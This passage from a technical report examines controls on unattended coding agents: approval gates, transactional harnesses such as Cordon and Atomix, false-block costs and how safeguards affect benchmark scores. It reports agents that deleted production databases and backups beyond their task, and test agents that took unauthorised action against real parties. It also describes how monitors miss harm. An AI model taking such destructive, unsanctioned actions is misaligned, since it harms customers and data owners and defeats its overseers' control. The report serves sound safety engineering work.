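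Crane had created the token to manage web domains and didn't know that it could also delete volumes. Crane wrote that Railway offered no way to restrict its tokens. Railway disputes this in Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, but acknowledges that its token-creation process didn't make the right choice obvious. Railway's dashboard delayed volume deletions by 48 hours, but the API the agent used deleted volumes immediately. Deleting the volume also deleted the backups that PocketOS could see.

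The company's newest usable backup was three months old. On Saturday, people arrived to collect rental cars, and the businesses had no record of their bookings. Jacobs (2026) reports in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* that Crane spent hours helping customers rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. Some newer customers were missing from the restored database, although the payment system was still billing them.

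Jacobs described the three months of data as permanently lost, but on 27 April Crane announced that Railway had recovered it. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) calls the recovery "apparently in full", and Abdelwahab reports that the customer has all its data back. Railway keeps off-site backups, separate from the ones customers can see, for disasters such as hardware failure. The recovery couldn't reverse the disruption or the weekend of manual work. PocketOS presumably also had to reconcile the recovered records with bookings that people had re-entered or changed in the meantime.

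After the deletion, the agent wrote a confession listing the rules it had broken. The confession is weak evidence of why the agent acted, because a model can write a plausible but inaccurate explanation. The deletion request and the overly broad token are better established, since Railway confirms both.

Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to its API. This protects a volume from deletion, but it doesn't protect the data inside from a destructive database command. In a Railway forum thread, *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a customer who had lost data to such a command asked for the same kind of recovery as PocketOS. A respondent said the situations were very different because Railway's safeguards in the PocketOS case applied to deleting a volume.

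Other providers' backups can have the same weakness. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Code deletes developers' production setup, including its database and snapshots* describes an agent that used an infrastructure tool to delete a database and the snapshots its owner relied on as backups. Amazon support helped restore the data within about a day. Developers should keep at least one backup that the agent's credentials can't be used to access, and should test restoring from it.

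### Compensating afterwards

If an agent merges a faulty change into a shared branch, a developer can revert it with a new commit that removes the change from the code but leaves it in the history. However, if the merge started an automatic deployment, customers may already have used the faulty version. A colleague may also have written code that depends on the change, and the revert would then break that code.

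Database researchers developed a systematic form of compensation, called a saga, in the 1980s. *SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) applies it to language-model agents. Each action takes effect immediately and has a matching action that reverses it. If an action fails, the system compensates for the completed ones in reverse order. For example, an agent preparing a software release might create a branch, open a pull request from it and change a setting on the test server. If the next step fails, the system restores the setting, closes the pull request and deletes the branch.

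Reversing actions in the opposite order helps because later actions often depend on earlier ones, but it doesn't help with anything other people did before the reversal. OpenAI also took a compensating action when it closed its model's pull request, but it was too late because other people had already acted. A compensating action can also fail, for instance if the agent has permission to create something but not to delete it.

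Chang and Geng tested SagaLLM on planning problems, such as rearranging a family's Thanksgiving dinner after a flight delay. Compensation in that test meant cancelling parts of a schedule, which is much easier than reversing changes to a live service. Their results therefore provide little evidence about coding agents.

### Holding effects until a commit point

A harness can avoid the need for compensation by holding an action until a commit point, when it accepts the work. For example, if an agent tries to announce a bug fix on Slack, the harness can hold the message until the tests pass and discard it if they fail.

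#### How Cordon works

*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to a whole task. It treats the task as a transaction, a group of changes that the system accepts or rejects together.

1. Cordon intercepts each tool call before it runs and assigns it to the task's transaction.
2. It applies file changes to a provisional copy of the workspace. The agent can read its own changes there, while the real files stay as they were.
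3. It places messages, network requests and other external effects in a queue.
4. It records which earlier results contributed to each file change and each queued effect.
5. When the task is ready to commit, Cordon checks the whole set against the user's intent, the agent's permissions and the system's policies. It may ask a person to approve a particular action.
6. If the set passes, Cordon applies the file changes and releases the queue. Otherwise, it discards the changes and cancels the queued effects.

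The record in step 4 lets Cordon connect separate calls, as a trajectory monitor does. In one example, an agent investigating an outage reads logs that contain a secret key, summarises them and prepares a Slack message from the summary. Cordon has linked the message to the logs, so it can treat the message as a possible leak even if the key no longer appears in its original form.

#### Tests of Cordon

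Chen and colleagues built 45 risky workflows by combining nine types of existing defence with five types of risk, such as sending out a secret or deleting many files. Without protection, the harmful effect occurred in all 45. Versions of the existing defences stopped 14, detected 5 only after the harm, and missed 26. Cordon stopped all 45 before anything took effect.

The 14 out of 45 is a total across several types of defence, each of which faced only the five workflows assigned to it. Chen and colleagues also designed the workflows around the kinds of risk that Cordon checks for. Even for similar workflows, a perfect result in 45 cases is consistent with a true miss rate of up to about 6%.

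Since every workflow was risky, the test couldn't show whether Cordon interferes with acceptable work. Chen and colleagues used subsets of two ordinary benchmarks to check this.

| Benchmark | Success without Cordon | Success with Cordon |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench | 87.5% | 90.0% |
| Terminal-Bench | 100% | 100% |

Chen and colleagues attribute the τ-bench difference to normal variation. It would amount to one extra success in 40 tasks. The agent completed every Terminal-Bench task even without Cordon, so these tasks may have been too easy to reveal problems that harder ones would.

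In tests on the risky workflows, approving every risky transaction raised average task time from 25.6 to 31.4 seconds, including the wait for approval. Rejecting risky transactions lowered it to 23.6 seconds, mainly because rejection ended some runs early.

Cordon is a research prototype, and it can contain only the actions it can observe. If a plugin doesn't declare what it changes, Cordon either blocks it or records that the action is outside its protection. Once Cordon releases an effect, it can help someone investigate or compensate for the effect, but it can't undo it.

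#### How Atomix decides when to release an effect

*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that carries out reversible actions immediately and compensates for them if the work later fails. It holds irreversible actions, such as sending an email, until the commit point. It can also delay actions such as local file writes if the developer marks them as suitable for buffering.

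Atomix is also designed for several agents working at once. It commits a group of actions only after the harness has closed the group to further additions and confirmed that all earlier work on the same resources is finished. If another agent has changed something that the group relied on, Atomix cancels the group and retries it with the new information.

Mohammadi and colleagues tested 500 messages that should not have been sent because the surrounding work had failed or been abandoned. Atomix released none of them, while compensation alone released 400, and restoring a checkpoint and retrying released 200. Every method delivered all 500 valid messages in a companion test. Two other methods of holding messages also released none of the invalid ones, once the researchers had adapted them to the email tool. The result is good evidence for holding irreversible actions, but not for choosing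 Atomix over other ways of holding them.

Atomix depends on developers classifying each action correctly. When the researchers deliberately misclassified the email tool, 300 of the 500 invalid messages were sent. A commit can also succeed only partly. If an agent has to publish a software package and announce it by email, the package may be published but the email service may then fail. No harness can guarantee that either both actions happen or neither does unless the two services support this themselves. Atomix retries a limited number of times, then stops and records which actions took effect.

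The three systems release effects at different times.

| | Cordon | Atomix | SagaLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible outside action, such as opening a ticket | After validation of the whole task | Immediately | Immediately |
| Irreversible action, such as sending an email | After validation of the whole task | When its group of actions commits | Immediately |
| If the work fails before release | Discards file changes and cancels queued effects | Cancels held effects and compensates for the others | Compensates for completed actions in reverse order |

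### When the agent needs the real reply

Holding an action also keeps its result from the agent. Opening a ticket returns a ticket number, and deploying to a test server returns an address where the agent can try the application. If the agent needs that information, the harness can make the agent wait or give it a substitute reply. Atomix returns a message that the action is queued.

If the harness holds back an agent's request and invents a reply, that reply can lead to further errors. Suppose an agent tries to open a ticket for a bug, and the harness returns the made-up number 812. If the agent cites 812 in its next 15 commits and the real ticket later becomes 815, all 15 commits refer to the wrong ticket. If the harness instead reports that the ticket is still waiting to be opened, the agent can use a placeholder. This doesn't help if the next step requires a colleague to read the ticket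 and answer a question.

This is a strong argument for letting reversible actions through immediately, as Atomix does. In its main example, a travel agent program makes real hotel and flight reservations and receives real confirmations, while the confirmation email waits. But other people can see those reservations before the commit and may act on them. Cordon avoids this exposure, but the agent gets fewer real replies during a long task. Cordon's benchmark results don't show how much the missing replies matter for coding, because Terminal-Bench tasks run mostly inside a container and seldom need a reply from outside.

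Smaller transactions reduce the problem, and Mohammadi and colleagues recommend that each one group the actions in a single phase of work rather than a whole long-running workflow. In the overnight migration, each handler could be a separate transaction, so a held action would delay only the work that depends on it. Where possible, a disposable copy is better still, because the agent can get a real reply without affecting anything live.

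### The database change in the overnight migration

The migration's database change needs several of these techniques. Suppose again that the change converts prices from pounds to pence. At 22:00, the developer creates a branch of the live database and gives the agent credentials only for that branch. At 04:40, the agent makes the change there and tests its code against the result. The harness holds the script for the live database until the developer wakes at 06:00, while the agent continues with the remaining seven handlers.

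By six, the branch is eight hours out of date. If an employee added a product without a price at three in the morning, the script may fail on a record that the agent never tested. Before releasing the script, the harness should create a fresh branch and rerun the script there.

The developer should also make the live change reversible. The script should add a new column for prices in pence and keep the old column instead of overwriting it. While both columns are in use, any price update has to change both. The developer should take a backup that the agent can't delete.

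Suppose the developer discovers at nine that the script converted some prices twice, so the shop is charging 100 times too much for those items. Customers have placed 200 orders since six. Restoring the six o'clock backup would erase them, while switching the code back to the old column would correct the prices and keep the orders. The developer would still have to refund anyone who had overpaid, and a refund might arrive after the customer's bank had charged an overdraft fee.

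The 12 branch pushes need less protection. The agent can push to its own branches, but branch protection prevents it from changing the main branch. If a push would start a deployment or notify the team, the harness should also hold it until six.

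## What the controls cost in time and completed work

The controls on the overnight migration all take time. A gate delays the calls it checks, an approval request may wait for hours, and restoring a checkpoint can discard good work. Controls can also save time, because a mistake that a gate blocks doesn't need repairing later.

### The length of a run

A simple formula adds up these losses and gains:

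L = W + G + B + H + S + R − A

L is the length of the run in machine time, including any waiting. The table defines the other symbols and gives an estimate for the migration.

| Symbol | Meaning | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| W | Length of the run without controls, including time lost to the agent's own mistakes | 528 |
| G | Waiting for automatic checks | 16 |
| B | Time lost to false blocks | 1 |
| H | Other waiting for people | 0 |
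| S | Saving checkpoints | 18 |
| R | Repeating work after a restore | 3 |
| A | Failures and rework that the controls prevent | 40 |

W is the planned eight hours plus 48 minutes, assuming that one night in ten the agent makes a mistake and has to redo all eight hours. For G, suppose that 263 calls reach a model-based check, as in the earlier calculation for auto mode, and that each check takes 3.7 seconds. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports roughly this delay for Caper, a system that runs each shell command in a restorable sandbox and has a model judge the effects before the command counts. The model took a median of 3.2 seconds to decide, and the sandbox added about half a second to each allowed command.

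B is based on a 0.4% false-positive rate and a 30-second retry after each false block. H is zero because the harness holds the pushes and the database change until morning while the agent keeps working. S is based on a save after every call at E2B's average speed, and R on a restore making the agent repeat half an hour of work one night in ten. A is based on the gate catching 83% of the ruinous mistakes, in line with Anthropic's 17% miss rate, which saves an average of 0.1 × 0.83 × 480 minutes.

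The total is 526 minutes, two fewer than without controls, so on these figures the controls save about as much time as they take. But the result depends heavily on A, the least certain estimate. If the gate caught only 19% of the ruinous mistakes, in line with the stress test by Ji and colleagues, A would fall to 9 minutes and the controls would lengthen the run by almost half an hour. At the higher catch rate, the controls save time if the agent would otherwise ruin more than about 9% of nights, and at the lower rate that threshold rises to about 41%.

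A covers only time, so damage has to be counted separately. Published success rates, such as AgentRewind's, don't measure time, so it is hard to estimate A from them.

The longest possible delay is H, the time spent waiting for approval. If the whole run waited from 04:40 to 06:00 for approval of the database change, H would be 80 minutes, about twice all the other delays combined. The agent converts five handlers an hour, so it would convert six or seven fewer by morning.

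### How false blocks add up

Now suppose the gate checks all 1,000 calls and all of them are acceptable. At a false-positive rate of 0.4%, it would wrongly block 1,000 × 0.004 = 4 calls on average. The chance of at least one false block is 1 − 0.996¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 98%.

The time lost to those four blocks depends on how the harness handles them. If each leads to a single 30-second retry, as Anthropic intends for auto mode, the total is 2 minutes. If the agent instead waits 20 minutes for a person's reply to each block, the total is 80 minutes.

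If the first false block stops the run until morning, the agent makes about 245 calls on average ((1 − 0.996¹⁰⁰⁰) ÷ 0.004). It works for about 2 of the 8 hours, and the developer accepts about 8 handlers instead of 32. With the same gate and error rate, the developer can lose 2 minutes or three-quarters of the night's work, depending on what happens after a false block.

The next table shows the effect of different false-positive rates. The last column gives the average number of checked calls before false blocks alone reach 20, auto mode's limit on total denials.

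| False-positive rate | Expected blocks | 30-second retries | 20-minute replies | Average run if the first block stops it | Calls to reach 20 denials |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 | 30 seconds | 20 minutes | 5 hours | 20,000 |
| 0.4% | 4 | 2 minutes | 80 minutes | 2 hours | 5,000 |
| 1% | 10 | 5 minutes | 3 hours 20 minutes | 48 minutes | 2,000 |
| 5% | 50 | 25 minutes | 16 hours 40 minutes | 10 minutes | 400 |

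At an error rate of 0.4%, a gate would wrongly deny about 20 of 5,000 calls, which would take about 40 hours at the migration's pace. A limit on total denials will therefore halt any run that is long enough, even if the gate's error rate is low and constant. For runs of several days, a limit on recent denials, like the one in Codex Auto-review, makes more sense.

These calculations assume that false blocks are independent and equally likely on every call. In practice, they probably cluster, because an agent may try several versions of the same command. If false blocks still averaged four a night but came in bursts of four, about 37% of nights would have no false blocks, and a run that stops at its first block would last about 5 hours on average instead of 2. But every burst would trigger auto mode's other limit, three denials in a row, which independent false blocks would reach only about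 once in 16 million calls.

Most sessions are too short for false blocks to matter much. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 4,300 Claude Code and Codex sessions from 43 developers. The median session had 25 tool calls, 90% had no more than 176, and the longest 1% had more than 1,400. If 0.4% of calls are falsely blocked, a 25-call session has about a 10% chance of a false block. A developer who tries a gate in ordinary sessions may hardly notice it, then find that it interrupts nearly every overnight run.

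*Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that Gusto, a business-software company, found that auto mode had denied at least one action in roughly 10% of its session transcripts since mid-May 2026. Anthropic presents this as evidence that auto mode's classifier is useful and doesn't slow legitimate tasks. The figure is weak evidence for both claims because it combines correct and mistaken denials and leaves out how long the agents took to recover. Converting it into a rate per call would also require the session lengths.

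### How long people take to answer

Experiments on approval usually measure how long people take to answer a prompt they are already looking at, which can be a matter of seconds. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), for example, included decision time among its outcomes when 80 volunteers made 12 approval decisions each. During a long agent run, most of the delay comes before anyone notices the request. If a request arrives at a random moment in an eight-hour night, the average wait until morning is four hours.

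Pull requests give a rough idea of how long people take to respond when they aren't waiting at the screen. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined performance fixes that coding agents had submitted. Developers took a median of 1.2 hours to merge a fix, and the middle half of merges took between 6 minutes and 16 hours. Rejected fixes took a median of 24.3 hours to close, though some closed automatically under one agent's inactivity rule. A single command takes less time to judge than finished code, so the 20-minute reply in the table is plausible for a working afternoon but optimistic for a night.

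Work also pauses when agents stop to ask questions or people interrupt them. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new Claude Code users interrupted about 5% of the agent's stretches of work, while experienced users interrupted about 9%. Experienced users also let the agent run without manual approval in over 40% of sessions, compared with roughly 20% for newer users. They appear to have moved from approving every action to watching the agent and interrupting when needed, which avoids most of the waiting but works only while someone is watching.

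The same study found that Claude stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, especially on complex tasks. *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real coding sessions, found that users interrupted Claude Code more often (3.5% to 5.2% of its turns) than it asked for clarification (3.0% to 3.2%). The studies sampled different users and tasks, which may explain the disagreement. Neither study's rates are a good guide to an overnight run, because most of the work they cover is short. In Anthropic's data, from before February 2026, the median stretch of work lasted about 45 seconds.

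A long wait also makes the next step more expensive. Model services temporarily cache the conversation they have processed, and reading from the cache costs about a tenth as much as processing the text again. Zhu and colleagues found that the cache often expires while people read, think and type. In their data, the median step read about 119,000 tokens from the cache. If the migration waits until six for an approval, the service probably has to reprocess a conversation of that size from the beginning.

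Some delays come from usage limits rather than controls. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) describes five research runs in which agents worked for 6.5 to 11.7 hours without requesting permission. These limits still stopped them, for a total of 6.3 hours in one run. Removing every approval prompt may therefore not be enough for a job to finish overnight.

### When checks change how much the agent completes

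The time formula assumes that the agent eventually completes the task. But a gate can make the agent give up, or prevent it from ruining a task that it then completes. The tests of Caper provide some evidence on both effects.

Wu, Chen and colleagues tested Caper on two sets of tasks. The first, SABER, has 682 development requests in which the obvious approach causes harm, such as leaking a password. In the second, a harmless-looking command runs a tool that secretly deletes or overwrites a file. The same agent, running on GLM-5.3-Flash, attempted both sets with and without Caper.

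| Tasks | Approval | Ended in harm | Completed safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| SABER | None | 19.7% | 57.4% |
| SABER | Caper | 6.7% | 48.6% |
| Hidden harm | None | 71.6% | 17.6% |
| Hidden harm | Caper | 7.8% | 60.8% |

On SABER, Caper prevented about two-thirds of the harm but also reduced the share of tasks completed safely by almost 9 percentage points. The agent more often declined the task or stopped to ask the user. On the hidden-harm tasks, Caper more than tripled that share. Caper explained its refusals, which often let the agent find a safe alternative. In one task, a deployment tool also overwrote a source file. Caper undid the command and explained the problem, and the agent then copied the files itself.

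Auto mode did less well in these tests, safely completing 44.0% of the SABER tasks and 7.8% of the hidden-harm tasks. With Caper replacing its classifier inside Claude Code, the figures were 45.5% and 40.2%. However, the researchers ran auto mode with an OpenAI model as the classifier and GLM-5.3-Flash as the agent, so the results don't describe the product Anthropic sells. They also built Caper and the hidden-harm tasks themselves, and ran each task only once.

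Both sets contain far more hazards than ordinary work does. Auto mode blocked 10.1% of commands on SABER, about 25 times the 0.4% that Anthropic reported for false blocks alone. Many of the SABER blocks were presumably correct, but correct blocks also count toward the limit of 20, so a run blocked at that rate would reach it after about 200 commands. On safe, routine work there is little harm to prevent, so a gate can do little except slow the work down.

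Checking also costs money. With Caper, the approver cost $0.0135 per SABER task, about two and a half times as much as the agent it was checking. The ratio was that high partly because the agent used a cheap model. Anthropic has stopped charging Claude Code subscribers for the tokens that auto mode's classifier uses, so for them checking now mainly adds time.

### Review as the limit on accepted work

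Extra machine time matters less if the developer can't review everything the agent produces. In the migration, reviewing 40 handlers takes 90 minutes, so a developer with only an hour free can review 26. The agent needs little more than five hours to produce those 26, so the controls could take up more than two and a half hours of the night without reducing accepted work. Three agents working overnight might produce 120 handlers, but reviewing them all would take four and a half hours.

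*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on this limit. The study followed 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's technology chief set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. By April 2026, the average active developer was opening 2.09 times as many pull requests as in early 2025.

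Review didn't keep up with the number of pull requests at the company, which grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew 1.5-fold, so the load on each reviewer doubled. The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. Human reviews also became less likely to include a written comment. The share of pull requests that received one fell from about 39% to 21%, while approvals without comment stayed at around 50%.

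Pull requests the company labelled as AI-authored took about 20% longer from the first human review to the final decision, after adjustment for size, author and month. The company kept up by letting work bypass human reviewers. The share of changes that developers later reverted didn't rise, which is somewhat reassuring, but He and colleagues point out that this measure misses incidents, hidden defects and hard-to-maintain code. The company was also unusually favourable to AI and didn't randomly assign developers to use it.

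Review of public code also appears limited. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found that 61% of agent-written pull requests in popular repositories had no recorded review, though maintainers may have read some without commenting. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that for developers who run fleets of agents, the share of pull requests with a formal human review fell below 30%, from about 50% for the same group in early 2024. Human comments per thousand changed lines fell by roughly half across all types of pull request.

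Automated review may not relieve reviewers much. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports a survey whose results didn't support the idea that using AI for review removes the difficulty caused by review volume. The interviews suggested that overloaded teams may be the ones that adopt AI review, which would hide some of its benefit.

If people approve more changes without reading them closely, the number of merged pull requests can rise faster than the amount of accepted work. A control that makes review easier, such as a separate commit and test result for each handler, may therefore be more useful than one that saves a few minutes of machine time.

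### Designs that cost less

#### Checking only risky actions

Checking every call in the migration at 3.7 seconds each would take 62 minutes. Checking only the 263 calls that could do damage would take 16 minutes, and checking only the pushes and the database change would take less than one. The expected number of false blocks is 4 for the first option, about 1 for the second and 0.05 for the third. But checking fewer calls means the developer relies more on the sandbox to contain the rest.

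Products from outside the large AI companies use similar rules. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a platform for scientific computing where agents can edit files in the user's project directories without asking. They must ask before submitting any job or writing elsewhere in the home directory, where a write could change their own permissions. Cursor asks only when an agent needs to leave its sandbox, and reports that sandboxed agents stop 40% less often than unsandboxed ones. That figure doesn't measure how much time users saved or how much more work they completed.

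Faster checks matter less for unattended work. In *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), 66% of surveyed systems could take minutes or longer to respond, and another 17% had no set limit. Faster checks can also be less accurate. The fastest model that Wu, Chen and colleagues tested took 0.3 seconds per decision but blocked nothing on the hidden-harm tasks. Better information was more useful. When Caper's approver received a report of what a command had done, the share of harmless commands it wrongly blocked in that set fell from 61.8% to 1.0%, and it took no longer to decide.

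#### Continuing after a denial

Letting the agent continue after a denial works best when it has other useful work or a safe alternative. If a false block stops the migration agent from running the test suite, it may convert 20 more handlers without testing them, leaving the developer more to check during review. The harness should record which checks the agent had to skip.

Some denials need a person's attention. For example, refusing to install a package that every handler needs can stop all progress. Sending a phone alert may then be better than losing six hours.

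#### Asking several questions at once

Suppose four questions come up in a run and the developer takes 20 minutes to answer each. If the agent waits for each answer, the run loses 80 minutes. If it keeps working on other handlers and the harness sends all four questions together, the run may lose 20 minutes or none. The developer also changes focus once instead of four times, which matters more when they supervise several agents. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites research showing that people monitor automation less closely when they are busy with other tasks.

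The agent may guess an answer and build on it. A wrong guess about how the new framework should handle logins, for example, could affect every later handler. Work that depends on a question like that should stop at once, while a question about the wording of an error message can wait.

Asking fewer questions is more effective than grouping them. Vorwerck reports that before auto mode existed, an engineer at the autonomous-driving company Nuro built a tool that approved the routine 90% of actions and sent anything sensitive to Slack. In a run of 1,000 actions, the remaining 10% would produce 100 messages, far too many for one person to answer overnight.

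#### Asking before the user leaves

Many of the questions a coding agent stops to ask are predictable. In Anthropic's study of autonomy, Claude most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops). It also stopped to clarify vague requests (13%), to ask for missing credentials or access (12%) and to get approval for an action (11%). A developer could resolve at least some of these issues, which account for 71% of stops, before starting an overnight run. A model assigned the categories. The study covers interactive sessions, so the mix may be different overnight.

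One way to reduce approval requests is to have the agent present a plan first. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* describes designs in which one decision on an abstract plan replaces approval of each step. The agent Devin has one checkpoint for the plan and another for the finished pull request. Approving a plan reduces later requests, but the agent still needs an approval gate because a plan can't specify every command.

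Answering early questions takes developer time, but it is usually worthwhile. With the fifteen extra minutes spent on them at ten o'clock, the developer could instead review between six and seven handlers and accept about five. A run that stops at midnight produces 24 fewer accepted handlers than one that continues until six. So even if review time is scarce, the questions are worthwhile if they lower the chance of a midnight stop by more than about 22 percentage points.

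### Whether controls increase output

Controls could increase output by making unattended work acceptable. If the developer would never leave an unchecked agent alone with a company repository, the agent wouldn't run overnight without controls. A controlled run would then add about 24 accepted handlers, even if the controls took two hours of the night.

Nuro's experience fits this argument. Its engineers disliked approving each command, but the company considered it too dangerous to skip permissions altogether. With auto mode, the engineer who built the Slack tool left an agent running from ten in the evening until five in the morning and found three pull requests. Vorwerck also reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. Some increase was inevitable, because the previous default required people to approve commands and auto mode mostly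 doesn't.

Anthropic says that auto mode users among its Team and Enterprise customers ship about 25% more pull requests, which is the most direct figure on output. The comparison is observational, and Anthropic doesn't explain its method. Developers who choose a new mode may already be more productive. At the company that He and colleagues studied, early adopters of AI tools were opening nearly two standard deviations more pull requests than their coworkers before they adopted any of the tools. The 25% gap could therefore exist even if auto mode had no effect.

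The count is also a poor measure of accepted work. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) cites an analysis of 6,000 coding sessions in which only 44% of agent-written code remained in the final commits. The Nuro and Gusto examples come from customer stories that Anthropic published to promote the feature, so they are evidence that overnight work is possible, but not of how much it typically adds.

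The effect of auto mode also depends on how developers handled permission checks before. By Anthropic's count, 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start with these checks switched off. For those users, auto mode removes no prompts and adds a delay to each checked call, so it can increase output only by preventing failures. For developers who approved every command by hand, it removes most of the waiting. An average across both groups therefore doesn't predict the effect on either one.

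A convincing test would assign developers or tasks at random to manual approval, automatic checks or no checks. It would follow the work for several weeks and measure how much of it people kept after a proper review, how many hours they spent and any damage the agents caused. The no-checks group would have to work in disposable copies of real systems, because few companies would let unchecked agents run on live ones.

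## What a capability score means when controls are on

Most published figures on coding agents come from benchmarks, and a benchmark score can change with the controls even if the model stays the same. A claim such as "the agent solved 62% of the tasks" therefore needs a description of the gate, limits and recovery tools used in the run.

### Three quantities behind one score

A single percentage can stand for any of three quantities.

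| Quantity | How to measure it | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted capability | Safeguards off, a strong harness, plenty of time | How much harm could this model do? |
| Harness performance | One fixed harness, with the same tools and limits for every model | Which model is better under these conditions? |
| Deployed performance | The product as sold, including refusals and waiting | What will a customer get? |

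The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), for example, measured unrestricted capability when it ran seven models through simulated computer networks in July 2026, according to its *Incident Report*. It switched off the developers' misuse classifiers and allowed internet access because a human attacker would have it too. AISI says the models aren't commercially available in that configuration. The results can help a government judge the worst a model might do, but a company choosing a coding agent would learn little from them.

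Testing without controls is also risky. In 10 of the 122 runs, an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations, and AISI is now adding monitoring that can block such actions as they happen. If a block closes a route that a real attacker would use, the score will understate what the model can do, so AISI would need to report the blocks with the score. Even with no blocks, a test gives only a lower bound on unrestricted capability, because a better harness or more time might produce a higher score.

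A deployed model's performance can differ from that of the underlying model, as with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Fable 5 is the public version of Mythos 5, with added classifiers for dangerous topics. A flagged request either goes to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, or gets no answer. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that ranks models, tested Fable 5 with this fallback on. Fable 5 ranked first with a score of 64.9, but it fell back to Opus 4.8 on about 8% of the tasks.

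*Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that another tester, Vals AI, published two sets of scores. On a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 scored 93.18% when Opus 4.8 answered the flagged questions as a fallback, and 55.56% when each refusal counted as a failure, which moved it from second place to 94th. These scores describe the performance customers get with the fallback on and off, but not how well Fable 5 itself could have answered the flagged questions.

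The fallback can also take over in the middle of a long task. On Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of such tasks, the pass rate was 22.8% on tasks Fable 5 handled alone and 17.6% on tasks where Opus 4.8 did some or all of the work. The two groups contain different tasks, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of switching. Claude Code recorded each switch in a separate log event, not in the answer, so an evaluator who didn't search the logs would have credited Fable 5 with Opus 4.8's work.

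Deployed scores also go out of date, because a developer can adjust its classifiers at any time. When Artificial Analysis (2026) tested Fable 5.1 in September, the fallback produced about 4% of the output tokens. This is a share of tokens, so it can't be compared directly with the 8% of tasks and doesn't show that the fallback had become less common.

### How controls change a score

#### Blocked steps

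Blocking an action lowers the score if the agent can't find another way to finish. Zhuang and colleagues tested this in their AgentRewind experiment. In one arm, the agent kept working after rejected submissions, as usual, but a small guard model reviewed each tool call before it ran. The guard received the task, up to eight recent messages, the proposed action and the results of two fixed checks, one of which was whether the action stayed within permitted folders. The harness refused an action if the guard judged it unsafe or gave an unreadable reply.

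| Success on MettleBench | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| No action review | 62.2% | 33.7% |
| Every action reviewed | 34.1% | 36.2% |

Action review cut GPT-5.4's success almost in half but made little difference to GPT-5.4 mini's. GPT-5.4 was nearly twice as successful as the smaller model without review, but the two looked about equal with it. Comparing the models only with review on would therefore have hidden a large difference in capability.

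The success rates don't show how many blocks were mistaken. In one example, the guard stopped the agent from rewriting a reference file, which seems correct because the task prohibited changing that file. Other blocks may have been unavoidable, because the guard was instructed to block credential exposure and the destruction of repository metadata, while one MettleBench task asks the agent to copy leaked credentials into a file and then erase them from the repository's history. The guard was also a model with only about 4 billion parameters, so the result is weak evidence about Anthropic's auto mode or OpenAI's Auto-review.

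With GPT-5.4 and the guard, only 40 of the 82 tasks had the same outcome in all three runs, compared with 74 when the agent restarted with notes. But the average success rate varied little, with a standard deviation of 1.2 points between runs. A team that ran each task once might get a reasonably accurate average and still be wrong about which tasks failed because of the guard.

#### Runs that a control ends

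A control can also end a run, and the score may then count the result as the agent's failure. Wang and colleagues searched the raw text of 184 failed runs by question-answering agents and found that the content-filter crashes described earlier had ended 26 runs in one group of 58. The other 126 runs contained no such crash. The filter had rejected the coordinator's request, but the collection's human labelers blamed other agents for 21 of the 25 answers written by the harness.

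The collection contains only failed runs, so the search can't show how much the filter lowered the success rate, and some of the 26 might have failed anyway. Wang and colleagues recommend reporting agent errors separately from runs that the harness ended. Both are failures to a customer, but separate counts let someone comparing models see how much of a low score comes from the filter.

Leaving such runs out can also bias the score. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI tested two of its models on only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified because of infrastructure difficulties. If the missing problems are harder than average, their scores will be too high.

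#### Time and memory limits

Suppose a benchmark allows 30 minutes for a task that the agent finishes in 27. If 60 of its calls each wait 3.7 seconds for a gate, the run takes almost 31 minutes and counts as a failure, although the gate blocked nothing. An evaluator comparing models could stop the clock during checks, but one measuring a product should leave it running because the customer has to wait too.

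The sandbox's memory limit can matter as much. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) describes a test of one Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six resource settings. The success rate was 6 percentage points higher with no cap than when the benchmark's recommended amounts were strictly enforced. Raising the limits to as much as three times those amounts mainly prevented crashes. It didn't measurably raise the success rate, because most of the crashed runs would have failed anyway.

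Above that level, the agent could use methods that were impossible below it. In one task, some models began by installing a full set of data-science packages, which used up the memory under a tight limit. Others wrote the mathematics from scratch and needed far less memory. Economical approaches therefore do better under a tight limit, while approaches that use whatever is available do better under a loose one. Anthropic advises scepticism about leaderboard gaps below 3 points unless the two setups are documented and match.

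#### Help during a pause

A person who answers an approval request can give the agent part of the solution. If the developer refuses the migration's database change and adds "keep the old price column", the finished work reflects the developer's knowledge as well as the agent's. A score for that work is fine as a measure of how well the two work together, but it overstates what the agent can do alone. Evaluators can distinguish approval from help by recording whether each reply contained advice or only a yes or no.

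Evaluators should record even minor help they give an agent. Zhuang and colleagues had to step in four times to end commands that were waiting for keyboard input. They reran each affected task and used only the run that needed no help in their results.

#### Extra attempts and feedback

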